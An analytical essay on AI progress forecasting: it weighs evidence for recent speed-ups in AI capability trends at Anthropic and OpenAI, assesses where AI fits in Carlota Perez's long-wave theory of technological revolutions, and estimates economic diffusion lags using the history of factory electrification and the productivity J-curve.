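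*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to its earlier, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Horizons had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling about every 3.5 months. The post attributed the change largely to reinforcement learning, which companies had been expanding much faster than their total computing power. They can't do this indefinitely, because once reinforcement learning has grown from 1% of training to half, a 50-fold increase, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Even if growth slows on that schedule, two years of faster doubling would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

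A reader of the post thought that METR's 80% time horizons already fitted this account, with little progress after GPT-4, a steep rise until o3 and then a return to the earlier slope. But METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come in the first year of the predicted window. After two years, the 2024 break counts as lasting by any reasonable definition, although the gains from reinforcement learning could still run out.

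### Anthropic's speed-up since late 2025

Anthropic's models began to improve faster about a year after OpenAI's did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of why. METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and AECI also covers unreleased models.

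Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates. Each compares growth since October 2025 with growth before then.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, main method | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3 plausible) |

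METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR noted that the estimates apply to well-specified tasks.

A single large model also affects the result. The commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had already argued against a jump without a change in growth rate. But if there was a jump as well as faster growth, the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9 times.

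METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI assistance had probably mattered more in late 2025. On this account, AI assistance is the main reason the fast pace has continued but not the main reason it began, so the date of the break is weak evidence that AI assistance is the cause. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence METR found informative because Anthropic redacted it, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

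One check is whether AI could be helping research enough to explain a doubling in the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats progress as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold rise in algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

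Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, which would be enough, but people judge their own productivity poorly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of equal quality, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Kwa's lower bound of two is compatible with Cotra's tenfold figure but leaves most of it unexplained.

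*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) proposes a simpler explanation. The 2024 break in the industry's best scores was really a break in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's scores showed no similar break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and the best scores overall are not rising four times as fast as they originally did. Nobody attributed the earlier break to help from AI agents, which were not yet good enough. The later break may simply have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

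Epoch's September scores support part of this argument. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, but only 1.3 times if the series ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5. There was no second break across the industry. In mid-August the record was still Fable 5's 162.5, slightly below the 164.5 expected from the 2024–2026 trend.

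However, Anthropic had already released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The model scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, and progress was then fairly slow until September. So nostalgebraist's account can be right only if Anthropic had the technique for months before training with it at large scale.

That account explains the public scores at least as well as AI assistance does. OpenAI's faster pace has lasted two years and began without much help from AI, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not by itself a sign of automated research. METR's case depends on internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. Both explanations could also be true, since larger-scale training could have started the speed-up and AI assistance could now be sustaining it.

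### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

The 2026 break, a sevenfold speed-up in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss, looks the most dramatic. A perplexity of 3 means a model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had three equally likely options. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year.

The sevenfold ratio comes from one way of fitting the trend. Other fits give ratios of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary of METR's work. The ratio is large partly because the earlier decline was slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that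 the gains resumed with GPT-5.3.

Some of the slow stretch may be an artefact of measurement. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokens are longer on average and so harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the loss figures understate the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later ratio. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

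The timing fits gw's leading hypothesis, which is that OpenAI was catching up. A model code-named Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the date of the break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again in between.

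The fast decline could have been a catch-up to a steadier trend. Four years at the slow rate of 0.022 a year and nine months at the fast rate of 0.156 a year lower the logarithm of perplexity by about 0.2, or 0.04 a year. If OpenAI had improved by 0.04 every year, about twice the slow rate, it would have reached the same level in November. However, OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss, which METR left out of its fit, so the fast decline had not visibly ended.

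Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve on 4 December. It helps somewhat, although Anthropic and OpenAI used different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. As with Christensen's disk drives, the apparent limit on pretraining in 2023–2025 was at least partly specific to OpenAI, and a forecaster who took it for a limit of the technique would have set the ceiling too low. Anthropic's smaller speed-up suggests that something besides OpenAI's backlog also contributed.

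### Why the measures disagree

A sevenfold speedup in pretraining might be expected to show up in broader measures of capability, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index has a matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll's summary, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a reason in a note of 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Both indices let models write at length, so better use of output can raise scores while the loss barely changes. The mix of these two strengths in OpenAI's models has varied over time. METR presents the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its research reports.

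Other evidence supports the idea that scores have two sources. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch's index but barely changed the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open-weight reasoning models overall (95% interval 35–75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies.

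The size of the puzzle depends on how much of OpenAI's earlier gains came from lower loss. If half did, a sevenfold speed-up in loss reduction would make overall progress four times as fast, which any index would show. But OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, so the share was probably much smaller. If it was a tenth, overall progress would be only 1.6 times as fast. After six months, scores would be about 4 points above the old trend, which is still inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

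The indices would show no acceleration at all only if progress in using output slowed down just as pretraining sped up. That could happen by coincidence, or because a company moved its limited staff and computing power to pretraining.

### What data would settle the disputes

Foster's choice of axis would help most with pretraining. OpenAI has published the loss of each model but not the computing power used to train it. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against computing power as the earlier ones, OpenAI only used more computing power. If they fall below the curve, its methods improved, and records of when researchers first tried those methods in small experiments would show how much of the improvement came from a backlog of existing ideas. Measuring loss per character instead of per token, on text that several companies share, would keep differences between tokenizers from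 distorting the comparison.

Data from 2027 will also help distinguish a new wave from a temporary jump. Under gw's explanation, the decline should slow that year as the backlog of research from 2024 and 2025 runs out, perhaps to about 0.04 a year. Another full year at 0.156 would be hard to explain with that backlog.

The most useful figure about Anthropic would be how much reinforcement learning went into each of its models. If its scores and OpenAI's rise at the same rate once this training reaches a similar scale, nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic started late is probably right. If AI assistance is the cause instead, it should speed up every company with good internal agents, so OpenAI's scores should show a second break after the one that reasoning brought in 2024. A late start at Anthropic gives no reason to expect that second break. Forecasting models in which AI speeds up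 its own development also predict that the pace will keep rising.

An experiment would provide more direct evidence than any trend. A company could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with and without its newest agents, then compare how much each team improves a model with the same computing power. Unlike counts of merged code or employees' impressions, this would measure the agents' effect on research itself.

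METR's hypothesis about output is the easiest to test. Evaluators could rerun the same models with a short, fixed limit on output length. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss and start rising faster in early 2026, while scores without the limit should continue their earlier trend.

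## Placing AI in the long waves of economic history

Test scores can show whether AI progress sped up over a year or two, but long-wave theorists study change over decades. They judge a technology's stage by who pays for it, how investors behave and what governments do. The version of the theory best known among technology investors comes from *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), by Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan scholar of innovation. People who accept her theory disagree about where AI belongs in it, and the forecast depends heavily on where they place it.

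### Perez's phases

Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. Each is a cluster of related technologies, usually with a newly cheap input and a new infrastructure, that changes how the whole economy works. An economy takes roughly 50 to 60 years to absorb one, in this order:

1. Irruption. The industries of the previous revolution are running out of profitable improvements. A new cluster of technologies offers some, but established firms have a lot invested in the old methods and adopt the new ones slowly.
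2. Frenzy. Early successes attract speculative money. Investors build more infrastructure than customers yet need, share prices lose touch with profits, and the gap between rich and poor widens.
3. Turning point. The bubble bursts and a recession follows. Public anger gives governments the support they need to regulate finance and create new institutions.
4. Synergy. Firms spread the technology through the economy, helped by cheap surplus infrastructure. If the new institutions suit the technology, most people benefit, and Perez calls the result a golden age.
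5. Maturity. Markets fill up, new products bring smaller improvements, and firms merge or move abroad to protect their profits. Idle money starts looking for something new.

The installation period consists of irruption and frenzy, and the deployment period consists of synergy and maturity. Perez expects each period to last 20 to 30 years.

A change in who pays for innovation drives the sequence. In Reaction Wheel's *The Deployment Age* (2015), the venture capitalist Jerry Neumann distinguishes financial capital from production capital. Financial capital comes from outsiders who want a high return and don't mind which product provides it. If they put a dollar into each of ten investments, and nine fail while the tenth returns twelve dollars, they have had a good year. Production capital is money that managers invest in their own firm's products and methods, and they regard a failed project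 as bad management. Financial capital therefore funds experiments with an unproven technology, while production capital funds predictable improvements to a proven one.

A crash shifts the balance towards production capital by frightening speculators and bringing in regulators. Decades later, the predictable improvements run out and speculators return. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez argues that this affects the whole economy at once because the industries of one revolution mature at about the same time.

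Governments largely determine how long the turning point lasts. It ends when they establish institutions that let firms use what the boom has built, according to *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012). The table combines the turning points from a figure in that article with the starting dates from Perez's book, as Ben Thompson lists them in his newsletter, Stratechery.

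| Revolution | Starting event | Crash | Turning point | Years from start to turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill, 1771 | Canal panic | 1793–97 | 22 |
| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Railway panic | 1848–50 | 19 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh, 1875 | Panics in Argentina, Australia and elsewhere that hit London investors | 1890–95 | 15 |
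| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | Wall Street crash | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 21 |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Dot-com crash and the crisis of 2007–08 | From 2007, with no end date | 36 |

### Where AI could belong

*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) places AI inside the fifth technological revolution, as a possible third leap after the microprocessor in the 1970s and the internet in the 1990s. AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors, and all three mechanise mental work. Perez compares AI to plastics, which arrived midway through the age of mass production, and to electricity, which arrived midway through the age of steel. Both transformed many industries without being technological revolutions in her sense. Economists usually class electricity as a general-purpose technology,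 and AI could likewise be one without starting a new long wave. A sixth revolution might later combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

AI's dependence on earlier technologies is a weak argument against calling it a new revolution. Microprocessors depend on electricity and cars depend on steel, yet Perez counts both as the start of new revolutions. Her three conditions for a revolution, which she gave Lebdioui, are more useful. The technologies must raise productivity across the economy, draw on closely related skills and knowledge, and bring a new infrastructure that widens markets. AI may well meet the first condition, and it shares most of its skills with the rest of computing. It fits the third less well, because it reaches its users over the existing internet. Data centres are new infrastructure, but they do not connect places or people the way canals, railways and the internet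 did.

Neumann also puts AI in the fifth revolution, but at its end. In the investment magazine Colossus in September 2025, he compared it to container shipping, which arrived late in the age of mass production. The first container ship sailed in 1956. The advantages were obvious, so once the idea looked workable, around 1965, every large shipping line entered the business. Capacity exceeded demand for years, prices collapsed and the survivors merged. Containers transformed world trade, but the profits went mainly to companies that used them to ship their goods, such as IKEA and Walmart. Neumann expects that a few model developers will remain, funded and owned by the largest technology companies, and that most of the gains will go to customers.

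Others had called the fifth revolution mature before the current boom. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) dates the revolution's deployment phase from the dot-com crash and predicts the next surge in the late 2020s, most likely in biology or materials.

If AI has instead started a sixth revolution, it is still in its installation period. Battelle, in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, attributes this view to technology's most vocal leaders but disagrees with them. Neumann objects that revolutions begin with years of cheap tinkering that hardly anyone notices. In 1976, the year Apple was founded, the *New York Times* mentioned personal computers four times, whereas AI is already widely discussed and a few companies control the leading models. But revolutions don't always begin unnoticed. The *Rocket* steam locomotive won a contest in front of thousands of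 spectators. And if AI's revolution began with deep learning in 2012, it had ten years of relative obscurity before ChatGPT.

Researchers who date waves by economic growth offer a fourth placement. Akaev and Korotayev (2016), in *Global Economic Dynamics of the Forthcoming Years. A Forecast*, expected a sixth long wave to begin rising in 2018 and continue until 2040 or 2050. They mention a proposal by Leonid Grinin and Korotayev that the wave's key technologies will be medicine, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, and information and cognitive technologies. AI would be part of this group but not its defining technology, and progress in medicine or materials would matter as much to the forecast as progress in language models.

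### One investment boom, four forecasts

All four placements must account for the same spending. The Irish Times article *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) put data-centre spending by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over 2025 and 2026, and cited a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion worldwide by 2029. The table shows what each placement implies.

| Placement of AI | Present phase | What should come next |
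|---|---|---|
| Third stage of information technology (Perez) | Prolonged turning point | A golden age if governments reform finance, possibly after another crash |
| Late product of information technology (Neumann) | Maturity | Consolidation, poor returns for most investors in AI models, and a new revolution that may start elsewhere |
| Start of a sixth revolution | Installation | More speculation, then a crash and several decades of deployment |
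| Part of a sixth long wave (Akaev and Korotayev) | Upswing | Faster world growth until 2040 or 2050 |

Even if the theory is right and AI is a sixth revolution, the forecast date of the crash depends heavily on when that revolution began. The first four turning points came 15 to 22 years after the start of their revolutions. The same interval would put the AI crash between 2027 and 2034 if the revolution began with deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, or between 2037 and 2044 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022.

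In principle, the source of the money should show which phase a technology wave is in. A reader of Neumann's 2015 essay objected that the real boom could not have been in the 1990s, because companies were about to spend $1.4 trillion on fourth-generation mobile networks, compared with perhaps $100 billion on broadband during the dot-com years. Neumann replied that the phase depends on who invests, not how much. Speculators had paid for the fibre-optic cables, while established firms were planning the mobile networks as low-risk investments.

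This test gives no clear result for AI. The four companies in the Irish Times figure are established firms expanding their own operations, which looks like production capital. But OpenAI and other developers grew on money from outside investors who accepted large losses, hoping for enormous returns. The four companies are also spending so much that it makes sense only if demand grows very quickly, so they may be speculating with their own money, which Perez's two categories do not cover well.

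AI's place in the long waves also affects policy. Perez argues that governments should leave room for experiments early in a revolution and steer the technology towards social goals from the middle onwards. Battelle suspects that technology executives describe AI as a new revolution partly because this supports their case against regulation. He accepts that AI could mark the internet's turning point, but only if it gives people in general, not just a wealthy few, control of the data the internet has produced.

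### Testing for long waves

Statisticians have looked for long waves in economic output with mixed results. In 2010, Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported a cycle of about 52 to 53 years in world output from 1870 to 2007, using spectral analysis, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths. That period covers only 2.6 such cycles and includes the slump between the world wars and the boom after the second. One deep slump followed by one long boom can look like a cycle even if nothing regular caused them. Solomos Solomou, in *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* (1987), rejected the long wave and found shorter swings instead.

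Neither result tests Perez's theory directly. Perez tracks the spread of technologies through society rather than fluctuations in output, so her dates differ from those of Akaev and Korotayev, who use output. They start the fifth wave in 1982 and have it rising until 2006, while Perez starts it in 1971 and dates the bursting of the bubble to 2000. The early 2000s are therefore part of the upswing in Akaev and Korotayev's scheme but the aftermath of a crash in Perez's.

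Counts of major inventions provide a more direct test, since the theory implies that they cluster. Neumann quotes the economic historian Alexander Field's summary of three such counts, all of which peak in the 1930s. Jacob Schmookler's count falls from 48 basic innovations in 1935–39 to none in 1955–59, and Gerhard Mensch's falls from 13 to none. The zeros are hard to believe, because the first container ship sailed in 1956 and engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959. It can take decades to recognise a basic innovation, so lists tend to undercount recent ones. The 1930s peak also fits Mensch's theory, that depressions stimulate innovation, better than Perez's, in which the most radical innovations start a revolution and the 1930s were a turning point.

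Clusters also arise by chance. If basic innovations appear at random, at an average of five every five years, about 7% of five-year periods will contain nine or more. Over 200 years, that produces two or three apparent clusters. Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested long lists of innovations in *Breaking the Waves* (2003) and found more bunching than chance would produce, but no regular long cycle. So innovations may well come in bursts that are too irregular for the date of one to help predict the next.

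Perez's dates are too few to support a precise forecast. The gaps between the starting dates of her five technological revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, with an average of 50 years and a standard deviation of about 13. If future gaps come from the same normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is 2 to 98 years, which puts the start of the sixth revolution between 1973 and 2069.

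The crashes are weaker evidence than they look, because financial panics used to be common. Britain or the United States had one in 1793, 1797, 1825, 1837, 1847, 1857, 1866, 1873, 1890, 1893, 1907 and 1929, or about one every 12 years. If panics happened at random at that rate, a 20-year window in the middle of a surge would contain at least one 81% of the time, and the windows for all four completed surges would each contain one 43% of the time. With 10-year windows, the chance for all four falls to 10%. The actual crashes came within a narrower range, 15 to 22 years after each surge began, which would be good evidence if someone had fixed the starting dates without knowing when the crashes came.

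Perez chose the dates of her waves in hindsight, and they vary between sources. Her book starts the age of mass production with the Model T in 1908, while her 2024 article starts it with Ford's assembly line in 1913. The 2012 figure puts the third turning point at 1890–95, but in the conversation with Lebdioui the golden age that should follow it runs from 1871 to 1914. Those are the usual dates of the Belle Époque and may be only a loose label, but they start the golden age four years before the revolution that produced it. Someone testing the theory would have to choose a measure of diffusion and a definition of a crash first, and then use them to derive the dates.

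### Perez's forecasting record

Perez made her best forecast in 2002, when many investors had given up on internet companies after the dot-com crash. Her book argued that the information revolution was only halfway through. By about 2021, as Thompson notes, more than four billion people had internet access, and the surplus cables from the 1990s had helped make that possible. Some of the best investment returns also came from large established companies such as Apple and Microsoft, as one would expect from the shift to production capital.

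Perez's main missed forecast is the golden age. Thompson points out that Perez treated the dot-com crash as the turning point in the introduction to her book. After the second crash, Perez (2011) stated in a set of slides that the new technologies were in place and ready for deployment. Neumann cites a 2013 paper in which she placed the world in the deployment period. Wladawsky-Berger (2017), a technologist formerly at IBM, quotes a 2016 passage in which she still expected twenty to thirty years of deployment ahead. But in March 2019 she wrote, "I see the present as the 1930s". By June 2022 she was asking why the golden age had been so long delayed. In her slides for *The world is at a crossroads*, Perez (2025) still places it in the future, with the comment "AND WE ARE LATE!"

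Perez may have been more cautious in private. Wladawsky-Berger has known her since 2005 and recalls that whenever he asked about deployment, she answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened. Her published forecasts were also conditional. In *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, Perez (2021) makes the golden age depend on governments. The introduction to *Carlota Perez*, an interview in strategy+business, predicted a boom but described its timing as "up to us".

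A forecast with that condition and no date can hardly be proved wrong, but her historical cases imply a date. The longest earlier turning point lasted 14 years, in the United States from 1929 to 1943. Counting 14 years from the crash of 2000 gives 2014, and counting from 2007 gives 2021. By her own account, no golden age had begun by either date, so a forecaster who relied on the historical pattern would have been wrong with either starting year.

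In 2022, Perez gave six reasons for the delay, which she summarizes in *Articles and Blogs*. Three concern the revolution itself: it changes mental instead of manual work, it is global, and its main infrastructure, the internet, arrived late. The three contextual reasons are China's rise, the power of global finance, and political and business leaders who stay in office into their seventies and eighties. *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (Digital Economy Dispatch, 2022) reports that she considers finance the most serious obstacle because asset prices keep rising with little connection to production. Lebdioui's conversation explains that governments and central banks rescued the financial system with cheap money after 2000 and 2008, so speculators never lost control as they had in the 1930s.

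The explanation from finance is plausible and follows from the theory, in which only a painful enough crash forces the change from financial to production capital. But if central banks can now soften crashes enough to prevent this change, the next bubble may not lead to deployment either, and the historical pattern is a poor guide to AI. Several of the other reasons were already well known in 2002, including that computers did mental work and that the internet was global. They would be more convincing if Perez had used them then to predict a longer turning point.

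Just Two Things offers the simpler explanation that deployment arrived on time but did not bring a golden age. By its dates, the deployment of cotton and canals (1797–1829) brought wage suppression and unrest, and that of steel and electricity (1893–1908) brought extreme inequality and violent strikes. In both cases, the main political reforms came around the end of the period. This reading keeps the timing of Perez's model but gives up its most hopeful prediction. Broad prosperity after a technological crash would then be mainly a feature of the decades after 1945, a single case. *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, on Carlota Perez's website, still lists as a research question whether information technology is at its turning point, in deployment or exhausted.

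### Other forecasts from long-wave theory

Neumann's 2015 essay is easier to score because its predictions covered about ten years. He wrote that the theory would be largely proven if they came true. The first was that information technology would become so common that people stopped noticing it, with online shops becoming just shops and app-based taxis just taxis. That has mostly happened. The second was that innovation would become widespread but small, as established companies took it over and speculative funding dried up. This was wrong, because large language models were a radical innovation and start-ups developed several of the best known. By 2025 Neumann himself was warning investors about how much money was going into AI.

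His later comparison with containers partly repairs the theory by allowing for a spectacular innovation during maturity. But if both small and spectacular innovations fit the maturity phase, knowing the phase does not help predict which will come.

Akaev and Korotayev forecast that the United States and other developed countries could enter a recession in the second half of 2017, and that world growth would reach its low point in 2017–18 and then accelerate. The American economy kept growing until the pandemic in early 2020, while world growth rose in 2017 and slowed over the next two years, the opposite of the predicted turn. They had based the recession date on log-periodic oscillations in American share prices, the pattern behind the financial-bubble formula that Jin and colleagues compared with their three waves of AI. By their own account, a group including both of them had used the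 method to predict the crisis of August 2011 nine months ahead, but one success and one failure are not enough to show that it works.

### What follows for capability

Perez's model is a theory of finance, institutions and the spread of technology. It gives reasons to expect that an investment boom will overshoot, that a crash will change who pays for innovation, and that the distribution of the gains will depend on political choices. Even on these questions, it is more useful for identifying what may happen than when. A forecaster could reasonably use it to raise the probability of a financial crash during the AI build-out, but it gives little reason to favor any particular year.

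AI can be late in an economic wave while still early in its technical development, so we can infer almost nothing from its place in the wave about what AI systems will be able to do. Plastics improved greatly after the 1930s and electricity after the 1890s, though Perez treats both as parts of a revolution already under way. Neumann did make a claim about the technology itself, writing in September 2025 that generative AI had already reached an evolutionary stage. Over the following year, METR's time horizons kept growing exponentially.

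Money is the only firm link between the two. Suppose computing power for training grows fourfold a year, and a crash slows this to twofold a year for three years. Computing power would then grow 8-fold over that time instead of 64-fold. If error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.1, it would fall by 19% instead of 34%. With an exponent of −0.5, it would fall by 65% instead of 88%. Better algorithms could make up some of the difference.

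Surplus infrastructure would help less after an AI crash than it did after the dot-com crash. Fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades, but AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Power connections and buildings last longer, so developers who survived a crash could buy both cheaply and fill the buildings with new chips once they could raise the money.

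## Estimating how long capability takes to reach the economy

An AI system that can do a task adds little to national output until someone builds a usable product around it, firms adopt the product and people change how they work. Forecasters usually start their estimates of this delay with the electrification of American factories, because historians have dated its stages and measured its effects.

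### The forty-year lag in electric power

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in a 1990 article that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that only 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb.

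Factories were almost as slow. Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and the table shows what happened next. The figures up to 1904 come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later ones come from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in American factories |
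|---|---|
| 1889 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Manufacturing productivity rose late and then fast. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

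Factory buildings explain much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one electric motor, or with several that each drove a group of machines, and left the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Builders could then put up light, single-storey factories with the machines in the order of the work, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that electricity saved energy but that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more. A forecaster who counted only the coal that electric motors saved would have missed most of their benefit.

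Few owners would scrap a serviceable building to get these gains. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, as large regional power stations replaced small ones. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants. Engineers and architects also needed years of practice to work out new layouts for each industry.

Electricity's share of factory power is a poor measure of this redesign. Even if electrified factories had produced all of manufacturing's output, a rise in that share from 50% to 80% could have raised productivity by at most 60%. Productivity actually rose 76% over the decade, so changes inside factories that already had electric power, or something other than electricity, must have caused much of the increase.

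David and Wright point to one such cause, the end of mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50–70% higher than a decade before, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. Britain gained less from electrification. Its factories electrified later but faster, and had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, yet productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling and management. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of how fast a technology will spread and how much its users will gain.

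The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. The productivity surge came 38 years after Edison's power stations, but only 25 years after the Niagara Falls station of 1894, which Jovanovic and Rousseau treat as electricity's arrival. For AI, counting from ChatGPT instead of deep learning moves the forecast by ten years, as with the crash dates in Perez's theory.

### Adoption lags across countries

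The electricity example covers only one technology in one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely between countries and was shorter for newer technologies.

That average is a bad estimate of AI's lag because it includes many poor countries that adopted old technologies very late. It also measures when a country took up a technology, rather than when most firms used it or when productivity rose. Measured by country adoption, AI has almost no lag, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release.

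Depth of use is a better basis for comparison. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports that poor countries now get new technologies nearly as soon as rich ones do, but the gap in how much they use them has widened. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology closes by about 4% a year, so it halves in roughly 17 years. Gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

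Comin and colleagues found that the spread of a technology does not follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively each adopter uses it. Firms may keep giving AI more work after the share of firms using it reaches its ceiling. An S-curve fitted to the number of users may therefore flatten long before the economic effect does.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can add to the apparent lag. Firms invest in a new technology by retraining staff and redesigning work around it, but statisticians record very little of this investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that this makes productivity growth look too low while firms are investing and too high when they later benefit.

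Suppose firms always use 100 units of recorded labour and capital, which can produce 103 units of output. While adopting the technology, they use 3 of the 103 units to build know-how that nobody records. Measured output is 100, so measured productivity is about 3% too low. After ten years they own 30 units of know-how and stop building more. If the know-how yields 10% a year, it raises output by 3 units to 106. Statisticians do not count the know-how as an input, so measured productivity is now about 3% too high.

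| Stage | Recorded output | Know-how built | Know-how used | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 103 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Building know-how | 100 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Using it | 106 | 0 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

Measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point in a J shape, although true productivity never changes. The table leaves out any contribution from know-how that firms are still building. If firms kept building 3 units a year while using 3, the two errors would cancel. The statistics are least accurate when this hidden investment is growing or shrinking quickly.

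Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 when the know-how that goes with computers and software is counted. In the 2018 working-paper version, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004, so it widened by about 0.3% a year. That is worth correcting for, but annual growth in output per hour fell by more than one percentage point after 2004, so this uncounted investment explains only a small part of the slowdown.

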